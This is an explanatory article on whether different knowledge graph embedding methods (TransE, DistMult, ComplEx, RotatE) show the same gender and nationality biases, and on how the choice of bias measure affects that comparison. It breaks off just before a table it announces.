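# Do different knowledge graph embedding methods share the same biases, and does agreement show that the data is the source?

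## What is a knowledge graph embedding, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist). Entities are things such as people, places and professions, and relations are the kinds of link between them. The best-known open example is Wikidata. Volunteers and software bots edit it, and it supplies structured data to Wikipedia and to outside programs. It has over 99 million entities, according to *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023). Freebase, an older graph of general facts, had around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities, according to *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013).

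Graphs of this size still have large gaps. Over 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and over 99% had no recorded ethnicity, according to figures collected in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020). *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) notes that in 2015, 58% of the scientists in DBpedia, a graph that draws on Wikipedia, had no link to their field.

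Link prediction means trying to fill such gaps from the facts already present. A program receives a triple with one end missing, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate. Some gaps are easy to fill. For example, Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* that a recorded city of birth determines the country of birth. Other gaps require a guess, since a person born in Athens probably has Greek nationality but may not. These guesses rely on regularities in the graph, including who tends to hold which jobs.

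### Four ways to score a triple

A knowledge graph embedding gives every entity and relation a vector, a list that may have from a few dozen to a thousand numbers. A score function turns the three vectors of a triple into a number for how plausible the triple is. To answer a query, the program scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

Rossi and colleagues sort the methods into three families by how the score function works. Geometric methods treat a relation as a movement through space and check how close it lands to the tail. In TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced, the movement is a straight shift, so the head plus the relation should land near the tail. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses rotation instead. It represents each entity as a list of complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, and the relation rotates each of the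 head's points by a separate angle towards the matching point of the tail.

Tensor factorisation methods start from a three-dimensional grid with one cell for every possible triple, and try to rebuild the grid by multiplying small vectors together. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) proposed DistMult, which multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. A triple scores high when its head and tail agree on the coordinates the relation gives weight to. ComplEx, by Trouillon and colleagues, does the same with complex numbers but flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, so swapping head and tail can change the score.

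Neural methods, the third family, learn much of the scoring function. ConvE, for instance, passes the head and relation vectors through convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. None of the four methods in the table below belongs to this family.

| Method | Family | Score of (h, r, t) | Symmetric | One-way | Inverse | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Geometric | −‖h + r − t‖ | no | yes | yes | yes |
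| DistMult | Tensor factorisation | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | Tensor factorisation | Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | Geometric | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, each rᵢ of length 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the formulas, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, Σ is a sum over coordinates, Re is the real part, t̄ is the tail with the sign of its imaginary part flipped, and ∘ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The last four columns show which patterns each formula can represent, following the analysis of Sun and colleagues. For example, marriage is symmetric, parenthood is one-way, "parent of" and "child of" are inverse, and "my mother's husband is my father" is a chain. DistMult cannot represent one-way relations such as parenthood because swapping the parent and child doesn't change its score.

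The designs are more closely related than their division into families suggests. ComplEx becomes DistMult when every imaginary part is zero. The negative of RotatE's squared distance equals twice the ComplEx score minus the squared lengths of the head and tail vectors. Agreement among ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE is therefore less surprising than agreement between DistMult and TransE, which have less in common.

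In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, TransE places a person at (1, 1), doctor at (4, 3) and nurse at (2, 1), and represents the relation "occupation" as the shift (3, 1). Adding the shift to the person gives (4, 2), which is 1 unit from doctor and about 2.24 from nurse, so the scores are −1 and −2.24 and TransE predicts doctor. The person is much nearer to nurse (1 unit) than to doctor (about 3.6), but TransE doesn't use those distances to make the prediction. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) illustrated the same situation in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* to explain why plain distances between entities, a common test of bias in word vectors, can mislead here.

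### Training and testing

Training has to find vectors that give true triples high scores. A knowledge graph mostly lists true facts only, though, and a version of TransE that saw nothing else could put every entity on the same spot and fit them all perfectly. The usual remedy is to manufacture false triples, or negatives. Bordes and colleagues take a true triple and replace its head or its tail, never both, with a random entity: (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist) might become (Marie Curie, occupation, jockey). For each such pair the loss is

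γ + d(true triple) − d(corrupted triple), or zero if that is negative,

where d is the distance in TransE's score and γ is a margin that the researcher picks. Vectors start at random values, and each training step moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the person in the example really is a doctor, and γ is 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2.24. That is below zero, so this pair causes no further change.

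Some corrupted triples are true. Yang and colleagues leave out any that the graph already contains, but a filter like this cannot catch a true triple that is missing from the graph, and training then lowers its score. If a graph had less complete records for one group of people, this error would affect that group more often.

Training methods also vary a good deal between papers, so two papers that report on "TransE" may have trained rather different models. Bordes and colleagues drew one corrupted triple for each true one, and Yang and colleagues drew two. Fisher and colleagues drew 1,000 and trained the model to pick out the true triple from among them; they also replaced the distance in TransE with a dot product. Sun and colleagues gave more weight to corrupted triples that the current model scores as plausible. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina,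 Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) counts the loss function and the method of sampling corrupted triples as settings to choose in addition to the score function.

Gender triples go through the same process as all the others. Under TransE, (person, gender, female) pulls every woman towards one spot, the point from which the gender shift leads to "female", and the matching triple pulls every man towards another. The vector of an occupation settles roughly where the occupation shift takes the people who hold it, so an occupation with mostly male holders tends to end up closer to where that shift takes men. If a second person, whose occupation the graph does not record, sits at (0, 0) instead of (1, 1) purely because of her gender triple, the shift takes her to (3, 1). That point is 1 unit from nurse and 2.24 from doctor, so the prediction changes from doctor to nurse. A recorded occupation would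 have pulled her vector back during training, but link prediction is meant for cases like hers, where the occupation is missing.

The score functions differ in how far they allow this. In TransE with squared distances, moving a person's vector changes the difference between the doctor and nurse scores by an amount that does not depend on the relation vector. DistMult multiplies each coordinate by the relation's value for that coordinate, so if the relation vector had a zero in the coordinate that separates men from women, that coordinate would have no effect on the occupation scores. Whether training produces such a vector has to be tested, but the formulas alone give some reason to expect different biases from the same facts.

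To test an embedding, researchers hold back some triples, hide one end of each and record where the model ranks the right answer among all entities. Hits@K is the share of queries in which the right answer ranks in the top K. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Ranks of 1, 4 and 20 would give an MRR of (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.43, and a Hits@10 of two thirds. The usual "filtered" version ignores other correct answers when computing the rank. If the query asks for a child of Barack Obama and the hidden answer is Natasha, ranking Malia first does not lower the score.

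Two datasets recur in the work on bias. FB15k-237 is a sample of Freebase with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. It comes from an earlier sample, FB15k, which kept only entities that had at least 100 mentions in Freebase and also appeared in a second database. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen found that about 81% of FB15k's test triples followed from a direct link between the same two entities elsewhere in the data, so they removed the duplicate and inverse relations. In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built the much larger Wikidata5m from a July 2019 copy of Wikidata, dropping every entity without a usable Wikipedia page. It has 4,594,485 entities (33% of them human), 822 relations and about 20.6 million triples. Both datasets were therefore filtered for prominence before any embedding method was trained on them.

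On Wikidata5m, Wang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.253 for both TransE and DistMult, 0.281 for ComplEx and 0.290 for RotatE. DistMult ranked the right answer first more often than TransE (20.8% of queries against 17.0%) but in the top ten less often (33.4% against 39.2%). Methods with equal accuracy can therefore make different predictions, and Méroué and colleagues found the same even for runs of one method that differ only in their random seed.

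### Which associations count as bias

Research on knowledge graph embeddings usually treats bias as an association between a sensitive attribute, such as gender or nationality, and a prediction, most often of a person's profession. In what they presented as the first study of social bias in these embeddings, Fisher and colleagues asked how much a person's gender alone changes the model's estimate of how likely that person is to have a given job. They warn that a fact-checking system using a biased embedding would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is.

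An association between gender and occupation is not necessarily a problem. In the Wikidata sample of Fisher and colleagues, 44 men and no women were baritones, and 1,754 women and 8 men were nuns. A model that links these occupations to gender has more or less learned what the words mean. The same sample held 6,664 male bankers and 280 female ones, and 1,896 female nurses and 212 male ones. Neither job is defined by gender, so a model that lowers a woman's score for banker because she is a woman is treating a historical pattern as a fact about her. Fisher and colleagues declined to draw up a fixed list of occupations that may vary with gender, arguing that the choice depends on the user and the application. That seems right, but it means that every count of "biased occupations" depends partly on someone's judgement.

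A model can draw a false conclusion from accurate data. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) gives the example of a graph in which every US president is male. The graph describes the past correctly, but a model would be wrong to infer from it that women cannot become president.

### Data bias and algorithm bias

Data bias is a skew in the stored facts themselves. For an occupation, Das and colleagues measure it as

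θ = (men with the occupation ÷ all men) − (women with the occupation ÷ all women),

so that a positive value marks an occupation as male-leaning. Dividing by the size of each group matters because the groups are so unequal: Kraft and Usbeck cite a count in which roughly 70% of the people in Wikidata are male and 20% female, with no gender given for most of the rest. In an invented graph of 800 men and 200 women, with 40 male engineers and 10 female ones, θ is zero even though four engineers in five are men. Whether that graph is biased about engineers depends on which of the two numbers one looks at.

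The skew also has more than one origin. Das and colleagues review earlier work that found Wikidata no more biased than the world it describes. Kraft and Usbeck are more pessimistic and cite evidence that women face higher barriers to getting a biographical entry on Wikipedia.

Algorithm bias is a skew in the trained model that the stored facts do not account for. In the TransE embedding of Fisher and colleagues, banker had a stronger link to men than priest did, although the graph held more male priests than male bankers (21,781) and fewer female ones (270). Priest is the more male occupation both by θ and by simple proportions. The method may have distorted the data, but a graph also stores where people studied, whom they married and what else they did, and any of those facts could tie bankers to other men. Fisher and colleagues say that the interconnected structure of graphs makes the cause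 hard to diagnose, so a gap between a model and the occupation counts is only weak evidence of algorithm bias. Kraft and Usbeck found that most studies up to 2022 had not separated the two kinds of bias.

In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) write that bias can arise from the collection of the data, the ontology (the scheme that fixes which kinds of entity and relation the graph admits) or the embedding method. They propose training several methods on one graph and comparing the results. A bias that appears under only some methods would point to the method as the source, while one that appears under all of them would be "inherent to the KG itself".

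The first, empirical question is whether TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, RotatE and related methods show the same biases when trained on the same triples. If they do, the second question is whether we can infer that the data is the source. The methods also all train against corrupted triples and compress millions of facts into short vectors, and these shared features could produce the same biases.

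## How is the bias of an embedding measured, and can the measure affect the answer?

To compare methods, researchers need a measure of bias that means the same thing under each of them. A well-known measure for word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, is the Word Embedding Association Test. It takes two sets of words, such as male and female ones, and uses the angles between vectors to check which set another word is closer to. On this test, words about science are closer to the male set and words about art to the female set.

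Closeness is less useful in a knowledge graph embedding, as the doctor and nurse example showed for TransE, because the score also depends on the relation vector. Under DistMult the mismatch between distance and score can be even larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and "nurse" are both at (1, 2), "doctor" is at (3, 0) and the occupation relation is (1, 0). The score is 3 for doctor and 1 for nurse, even though "nurse" is at the same point as the person. Fisher and colleagues argue that distances between entities become less informative as the score function gets more complicated. If so, a distance-based test could find differences between methods that are unrelated to their predictions.

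An alternative is to compare a man's scores with a woman's. Fisher and colleagues tried this with Barack and Michelle Obama, subtracting her score from his for every profession in their Wikidata embedding. Zoologist was the most "male" profession, and supervillain and ballet dancer were also in the top 20. Military commander was among the 20 most "female" professions, although the graph had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. When they repeated this with Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the 20 most "male" professions were the same (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and only one of the 20 most "female" (editor), by our count from the published lists. A person's vector depends heavily on the particular triples that mention them, only one of which gives their gender.

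Averaging over many couples would not fix this. The model gives high scores for military commander to people recorded as military commanders, all of whom are men. The average gap would therefore mostly show that the model reproduces its training data, whereas Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether gender alone changes the score.

### The score-change measure

Their solution is to take one person, make that person slightly "more male" by the model's own standard, and see what happens to each occupation's score. Let s(h, r, t) be the score of a triple and x the person's vector. Let **m** and **f** be the vectors of "male" and "female", **o** the vector of an occupation such as banker, **g** the gender relation and **q** the occupation relation. The model's preference for calling the person male is

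D(x) = s(x, g, m) − s(x, g, f).

The gradient of D, written ∂D/∂x, is the direction in which a small move of x raises D fastest. The person moves a little in that direction,

x′ = x + α ∂D/∂x,

where α is the step size (0.01 in their experiments). The change in the occupation's score is

s(x′, q, o) − s(x, q, o),

and its average over all the people in the graph is the occupation's bias score. A positive score means that making people more male makes the occupation more plausible for them.

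The measure needs no retraining, so it works on embeddings that others have published. Kraft and Usbeck describe a more compute-intensive variant by Du and colleagues (2022), who switch a person's recorded gender, retrain the whole model and compare the errors.

### What the measure computes under each method

Fisher and colleagues' approach applies to any score function, as they stress, but it computes rather different quantities depending on the function. The derivations below, which are not in their paper, put each score function into the formulas above.

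The version of TransE that they trained scores a triple as (h + r) · t, a dot product. This gives

D(x) = (x + g) · (m − f),

so the gradient is m − f, and the person moves to x + α(m − f). The change in the occupation's score is then

(x + α(m − f) + q) · o − (x + q) · o = α (m − f) · o.

The formula no longer contains the person or either relation vector, so the score is the same for everyone in the graph, and averaging over them gives the same result as using one person. The TransE ranking of occupations does not depend on α, but the scores double when α doubles. A footnote in the paper describes the TransE result as independent of α, which is true only of the ranking.

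What remains is a dot product between an occupation's vector and the direction from "female" to "male", which is close to the kind of test used on word embeddings. The test is legitimate here because this version of TransE also scores triples with a dot product. As a simpler alternative, Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, projected each occupation's vector onto the line between "male" and "female" and took the length of the projection as the amount of bias. For dot-product TransE, the two measures differ only by a constant factor and by the sign, which the length of the projection omits.

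DistMult and ComplEx also have scores that are linear in the person's vector, so the person drops out again. The relation vectors stay:

DistMult: α Σ gᵢ qᵢ (mᵢ − fᵢ) oᵢ

ComplEx: α Re(Σ ḡᵢ qᵢ (mᵢ − fᵢ) ōᵢ)

where a bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. The relations can change the answer. Suppose m − f is (1, −1), engineer is at (3, 1) and nurse is at (1, 4). With α at 0.01, dot-product TransE gives engineer 0.02 and nurse −0.03. If DistMult had the same entity vectors, with a gender relation of (1, 1) and an occupation relation of (1, 0), engineer would get 0.03 and nurse 0.01. Nurse would have changed from a female occupation to a slightly male one.

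The cancellation matters for a study by Das and colleagues, who trained each embedding on people from 13 countries and regions together and then measured bias for each place separately. If they applied the measure as they describe it, an occupation must have the same ComplEx score in every country, and the same DistMult score. The countries' rankings can then differ only because their records contain different occupations.

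Methods that use distances behave differently. If TransE scores a triple by the plain distance −‖h + r − t‖, the gradient depends on where the person is. Let u(m) be the arrow of length 1 that points from "male" to the spot where the gender shift takes the person, and define u(f) and u(o) in the same way for "female" and for the occupation, using the occupation shift for u(o). For a small step, the change is roughly

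α u(o) · (u(m) − u(f)).

All three arrows vary from person to person, so the average over people now matters. RotatE is similar, but its relations rotate the person's vector instead of shifting it.

The measure also depends on the choice of distance. With squared distances, the person adds the same amount to every occupation's score, so TransE ranks occupations exactly as the dot product would. Das and colleagues used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. With this distance, the step changes only the coordinates in which the shifted person lies between "male" and "female", because moving any other coordinate brings the person closer to both or to neither.

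### Why only the rankings are comparable

The size of the score change depends on the method's units. Under the plain distance, the person's vector can move by at most 2α, so no distance can change by more than 2α. With α at 0.01, no occupation's score change can exceed 0.02 under TransE or RotatE, however biased the embedding is. The dot-product methods have no such limit. Doubling every vector in a DistMult embedding multiplies all its triple scores by eight, which leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the score-change measure by 16. The same doubling multiplies the measure by four under dot-product TransE and hardly changes it under the plain distance.

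Two embeddings that make identical predictions can therefore have very different bias scores. The gender scores that Keidar and colleagues report, 1.566 for TransE and 0.010 for RotatE, are not evidence that TransE is more biased. They note that a measure built on the score function is likely to be sensitive to the embedding method. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that the measure should be used only to compare embeddings of the same kind.

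That is probably too strict. Multiplying all of a method's scores by a constant does not change their order, so it is still reasonable to compare which occupations two methods rank highest. But a rank does not show how large the bias is, and the top 20 occupations may be only marginally more biased than the next 20.

The measure also captures only part of the difference between men and women in a graph. It moves a person's embedding in the direction that the model uses to score gender and changes nothing else about the person. Women in the graph may have studied different subjects from men or won different prizes, and the model can use those facts to predict their occupations.

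### Measures that use predictions

Another approach is to compare the occupations that a model predicts for actual men and women. Keidar and colleagues use demographic parity distance,

DPD = Σₐ |P(ŷ = a | s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | s = 0)|,

where ŷ is the predicted occupation, s is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and the sum runs over all occupations a. It is zero when both groups receive each prediction equally often, and its maximum is 2. For an attribute with many values, such as nationality, they compute a distance for each value and take the plain average, so a small nationality has as much influence as a large one.

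Predictive parity distance compares how often the predictions are right:

PPD = Σₐ |P(y = a | ŷ = a, s = 1) − P(y = a | ŷ = a, s = 0)|,

where y is the recorded occupation. The probability in this formula is the precision, the share of people predicted to be lawyers who really are lawyers. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, use the same gap but average it over occupations. Keidar and colleagues also describe their measure as a comparison of precision, but their printed formula has y and ŷ the other way round. That version compares the true positive rate, the share of actual lawyers whom the model predicts to be lawyers. The paper leaves it unclear which of the two they computed.

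The difference can be large. Take 100 men and 100 women who are all either lawyers or actors, with invented numbers:

| | Actual lawyers | Predicted lawyers | Correct lawyer predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Women | 40 | 20 | 16 |

The classifier labels 60% of the men and 20% of the women as lawyers, and everyone else as actors, so the demographic parity distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A perfect classifier would have scored 0.4, because the men and women really do differ in occupation. Precision is 80% for lawyers of both sexes (48 of 60 and 16 of 20) and 70% for actors of both sexes (28 of 40 and 56 of 80). The predictive parity distance is therefore zero, even though the classifier finds 80% of the male lawyers and only 40% of the female ones.

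According to *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), this gap in true positive rates is the standard measure for a related task, predicting occupations from short biographies. To combine the gaps for separate occupations, *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) averages them, while *Choose Your Lenses* adds them up and also correlates them with the percentage of women in each occupation. In the example, the women's rate minus the men's is −0.40 for lawyers and +0.23 for actors. These gaps add up to −0.17 if the signs are kept and 0.63 if they are ignored.

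*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das, Soni and colleagues, 2025) uses the true positive rate together with the false positive rate, which is the share of people without an occupation to whom the classifier assigns it. Its criterion of "equal opportunity" requires the same true positive rate for both groups, and "equalised odds" requires the same false positive rate as well. The example fails both criteria, and its classifier wrongly labels 30% of the male actors as lawyers but only 7% of the female ones. In general, if an occupation is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise precision and both rates at once, so researchers have to choose between the measures.

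### The added classifier

Keidar and colleagues trained an additional classifier to predict a person's profession from the person's embedding vector. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for FB15k-237 and a small neural network for Wikidata5m. The classifier chose among the five or ten most common professions and a class called "OTHER". Das, Soni and colleagues also pass their embeddings to a classifier, and they hide the links between people and occupations while training the embeddings.

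This puts all the methods on one scale, but the classifier does not use the score function, which is where the methods differ most. Even if DistMult's occupation relation gave no weight to the coordinate that separates men from women, a random forest could still use that coordinate. Two methods might then look equally biased only because the same kind of classifier extracts gender from both.

The classifiers were not very accurate either. On FB15k-237, they classified between 49.9% and 51.7% of people correctly, depending on the embedding. Averaged over the six classes with equal weight, accuracy was 33% to 36%, compared with 17% for guessing. This matters because a classifier can have a low demographic parity distance simply because it is inaccurate. In an example from Keidar and colleagues, all photographers in a graph are Christian, so an accurate classifier would have a high distance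 with respect to Christianity, while a random one would have a low distance. An embedding that stores little about people could therefore seem fair.

Das and colleagues rejected the measure for their study, arguing that it reflects the underlying data more than the embedding and depends heavily on the classifier and the number of classes. The number of classes matters because a model that predicts nursing for women and engineering for men shows no gap if both occupations fall under "OTHER".

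Schwertmann and colleagues avoid the extra classifier by taking the entity that each model ranks first as its prediction. This method still uses the score function and also works for models that have no comparable vectors. However, it can use only the facts in the test set, which included 1,020 occupation facts about people of known gender, 149 of them about women. Six of these facts were about female lawyers, none were about female screenwriters, and only one was about a female footballer, so the true positive rate for female footballers can only be 0 or 100%.

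Using only the top answer also ignores the rest of the ranking. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025), on link prediction in ordinary graphs, argues that a fair method should also prevent one group from dominating the top positions, and it borrows a measure of exposure from research on search engines. Bourli had already used a similar measure for knowledge graphs, which takes the K people the model ranks highest for an occupation and compares the number of men among them with the number expected from the occupation's actual share of men. This comes closer than demographic parity to separating the model's contribution from the data's, because a model that only reproduces the existing shares would show no difference.

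### Counting bias in the data

Researchers also need to measure bias in the data to tell whether an embedding has added any. The difference θ from the previous section, the share of men with an occupation minus the share of women with it, comes from work by Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura. In her thesis, Bourli considers four versions, which differ in whether they adjust for the number of men and women in the graph and whether they take a difference or a ratio.

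Allowing for group size can reverse the result. In Bourli's example, a graph has 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women have the same occupation. The occupation is strongly female if we compare the share of each gender that holds it (0.09 − 0.80 = −0.71), but slightly male if we divide the difference in headcount by the number of people in the occupation ((90 − 80) ÷ 170 = 0.06). Bourli chose the difference in shares, partly because it gives more weight to popular occupations, whose vectors also appeared to be more biased in her experiments.

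That choice has a large effect on the ranking. Bourli's Wikidata sample had about 1.68 million men, and its most male occupation was footballer, with a score of 0.092. An occupation with 700 men and no women would score only about 0.0004. The score-change measure does not inherently give large occupations higher scores. On FB13, a small sample of Freebase, Bourli found that under TransE, the popularity of occupations leaning towards Catholics had a correlation of 0.58 with their projection scores and 0.0 with their score-change scores. There were only 19 such occupations, so the exact numbers mean little, but most of her other comparisons differed in the same direction.

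A mismatch between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that a method has distorted the data. Das and colleagues measure the mismatch by averaging 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ over the top 20 occupations by θ, where r₁ is an occupation's rank by θ and r₂ is its rank by score change. This average can't exceed about 0.18, the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/20, so values that look small can mean almost complete disagreement. Some disagreement would appear even if the embedding reproduced the data faithfully, because θ favours large occupations.

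The cut-off for calling an occupation neutral also requires judgement. Bourli plots the number of neutral occupations at different thresholds and picks the threshold where that number rises sharply, which was 0.0001 for gender in Wikidata and 0.01 for ethnicity in FB13. More generally, Kraft and Usbeck found that researchers mostly accept a bias measure as valid if its results match familiar stereotypes, and seldom say how to distinguish a weak bias from random variation. The table shows how far each measure can be used to compare methods.

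| Measure | What it uses | What stays the same across methods | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based data bias (θ) | Stored triples | Everything, as it uses no embedding | Nothing between methods; it gives a baseline |
| Projection | Vectors of the occupation, "male" and "female" | The formula, whatever the score function | Rankings, though they may not match the model's predictions |
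| Score change | The model's scores before and after a small step | Step size and the pair of attribute values | Rankings only |
| Demographic parity distance, with an added classifier | Predictions from people's vectors | Type of classifier, occupation classes and people | Sizes, but the classifier may cause some of the agreement |
| Predictive parity distance or true positive rate gap, with an added classifier | The same predictions and the recorded occupations | Type of classifier, occupation classes and people | Sizes, with the same problem |
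| The same gaps, from the model's own top answer | The entity that the model ranks first | Test facts and occupation classes | Sizes, if the groups are large enough |
| Share of men in the top K | The people whom the model ranks highest for an occupation | K and the expected share | Sizes |

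## Do different methods agree on the broad pattern of bias?

Two studies trained several embedding methods on the same facts and found similar broad patterns of bias with each. In 2021, Keidar and colleagues ranked attributes such as gender and nationality by how strongly they were linked to predicted professions. In 2025, Das and Soni grouped 21 countries and regions by the biases they found in predictions from Wikidata. Both studies passed the embeddings to an added classifier, so the agreement might come from the facts in the graph, the classifier or the way the researchers summarised the results.

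### Which attributes have the strongest link to profession

Keidar and colleagues trained TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE on FB15k-237 and downloaded ready-made Wikidata5m embeddings for the same four methods. The table gives the FB15k-237 scores for the three most common attributes of people.

| Measure | Attribute | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | Gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
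| | Languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| | Nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| Predictive parity distance | Gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| | Languages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| Score change | Gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| | Languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| | Nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

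All four methods rank the three attributes in the same order of bias by demographic parity distance, which compares how often each group receives each predicted profession. Nationality is the most biased, followed by languages and then gender. If each method had ranked the attributes at random, the chance of all four agreeing would be 1 in 216. The methods also agree on predictive parity distance, which compares how often the predictions are right for each group, but the order there is nationality, gender, languages.

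The zeros for languages are odd because real groups rarely have exactly equal precision. A zero under every method might mean there was little or nothing to compare, for instance because few speakers of a language received a given prediction.

The score-change measure gives a different result. The most biased attribute is gender under TransE and DistMult, and languages under ComplEx and RotatE. Nationality is the least biased under three of the four methods. According to a caption in the paper, nationality has the highest scores in all embeddings, but this is true only for the two parity distances.

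On Wikidata5m, Keidar and colleagues published only the parity distances. The demographic ones were:

| Attribute | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played on a team | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Sport | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Given name | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Languages spoken | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
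| Place of birth | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The relations "position played" and "sport" rank highest for bias under every method. But this is hardly a social bias, since someone with a recorded playing position is almost certainly an athlete. Keidar and colleagues say that a user might choose to leave these two relations alone because they are so closely related to profession. Any embedding that stored much about people would rank both relations near the top.

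The methods agree less on the other four attributes, which are more informative. By our calculation, the rank correlation between pairs of methods is at least 0.83 over all six attributes. Without the two sporting attributes, it falls to between 0.4 and 0.6 for every pair except ComplEx and DistMult, which are closely related and rank the four identically. The scores are also close together (for TransE, 0.53 for country of citizenship and 0.52 for place of birth), so small random differences could change the order.

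Predictive parity distance is less consistent across methods here than on FB15k-237. It is highest for given name under TransE, for position played under ComplEx and DistMult, and for position played and languages equally under RotatE. Sport, which ranks second by the other measure, scores zero under every method.

The Wikidata5m results do not include gender. Given name probably partly stands in for it, because most given names are mainly male or mainly female. Keidar and colleagues single out given name as a candidate for debiasing because a name should not normally affect a person's occupation.

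### The data or the classifier

Keidar and colleagues write that the shared patterns on FB15k-237 might imply that the biases are "inherent to the data itself or to the classifier" rather than coming from the embedding methods. The classifier could be a source because all four embeddings of a graph went through the same type of classifier, with the same profession classes.

The random forest for FB15k-237 was right only about half the time with every embedding. Its trees had a maximum depth of four, so each predicted a person's profession from at most four yes-or-no tests on that person's vector. A classifier this simple can use only fairly coarse information, which may well be much the same in any embedding.

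The link prediction results support this suspicion. RotatE ranked the right answer in the top ten for 44.6% of queries, TransE for 42%, DistMult for 36.6% and ComplEx for only 18.3%. Yet the classifier's accuracy varied by less than two percentage points, and it did better with ComplEx than with TransE or DistMult. The ComplEx figures also look wrong because the shares of right answers in first place, in the top three and in the top ten are all 18.3%, which would mean the model never ranked a right answer between second and tenth. Either something went wrong in training or testing, or the table has an error. If the embedding was faulty, its agreement with the other three on the order of the attributes is weak evidence of how properly trained embeddings represent people.

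On Wikidata5m, the neural network did better, with an accuracy of 63% to 70%. Averaged over the 11 classes with equal weight, its accuracy was 61% for TransE, 55% for ComplEx and DistMult, and 44% for RotatE, against 9% for guessing. But higher accuracy makes agreement between methods easier to explain without bias. A perfect classifier would return everyone's recorded profession, so the demographic parity distance would be the same for every embedding. When reasonably accurate classifiers agree, then, part of the reason is that they get many of the same people right. That part of the agreement comes from the data, but it reflects the actual distribution of professions rather than any inference the embedding draws from nationality or sex.

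Keidar and colleagues do not report the distances for the recorded professions, so we cannot tell whether the predictions reproduce the bias in the data or add to it. For example, if nationality had a distance of 0.28 in the predictions, a distance of 0.30 in the records would mean the embeddings were reproducing the data, while a distance of 0.10 would mean something was adding to it. They also report distances for only one type of classifier per dataset, so we cannot see whether another type would have ranked the attributes differently.

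The methods no longer agree when bias is measured by score change, which needs no classifier. The classifier may have caused the agreement, but the disagreement may also arise because an attribute can score high under the dot-product methods just by having values whose vectors are far apart. It is also unclear how Keidar and colleagues combined the occupations. For gender under TransE, the largest change they list for any one occupation is 0.037, so the total of 1.566 must add up dozens of occupations. If they kept the signs, male and female biases would partly cancel out. Neither the disagreement on this measure nor the agreement on the parity distances is therefore good evidence of whether the methods share the same biases.

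### How small groups inflate the distances

Comparing nationality to gender is also a problem because gender has two values in these datasets, both with many people, while nationality has many values, some of them rare. Keidar and colleagues dropped any value that appeared fewer than ten times in the test set, so a nationality with only ten people in that set could count as much as the largest one.

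Small groups produce large distances by chance. Suppose a classifier predicts "actor" for 20% of people, regardless of nationality, and the test set has ten Swedes. On average two of them will receive the prediction, but it could easily be none or four. If the rest of the test set is large enough for its rate to be almost exactly 0.2, the expected gap between the Swedes and everyone else is

E|X/n − p| = (2k/n) · C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹,

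where X is the number of Swedes predicted to be actors, n is the size of the group, p is the true rate, k is the smallest whole number above np, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With n = 10, p = 0.2 and k = 3, this comes to 0.097. So we should expect a gap of about 0.10 for this one occupation even though nationality has no effect at all.

The demographic parity distance adds up such gaps over all classes. We calculated the values in the next table ourselves. The last column assumes that the classifier puts half of all people in "OTHER" and a tenth in each of five named professions, regardless of nationality.

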